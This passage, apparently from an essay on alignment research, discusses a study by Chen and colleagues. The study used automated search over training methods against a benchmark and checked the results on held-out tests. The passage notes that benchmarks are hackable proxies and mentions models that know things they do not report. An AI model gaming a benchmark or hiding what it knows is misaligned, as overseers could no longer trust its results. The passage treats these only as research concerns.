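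A benchmark is a proxy for the property people want, so the theorem about hackable rewards also applies to this search. Chen and colleagues therefore checked the best methods on a benchmark that the search hadn't used, and in long conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The improvements carried over to both. There seems to be little reason to begin with a theorem about a tabular learner when people can already measure the failure.

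The method requires an existing benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public tests for them existed. They contrast these failures with problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report, where flawed human judgement could let an automated researcher's mistakes through. Theory can help more with problems of that kind, and the most useful part may be the definition. In the proposal about irreversible actions, the recovery procedure could become a benchmark. An automated researcher could then look for training methods that pass it, and the penalty formula would be worth having if it shortened that search.
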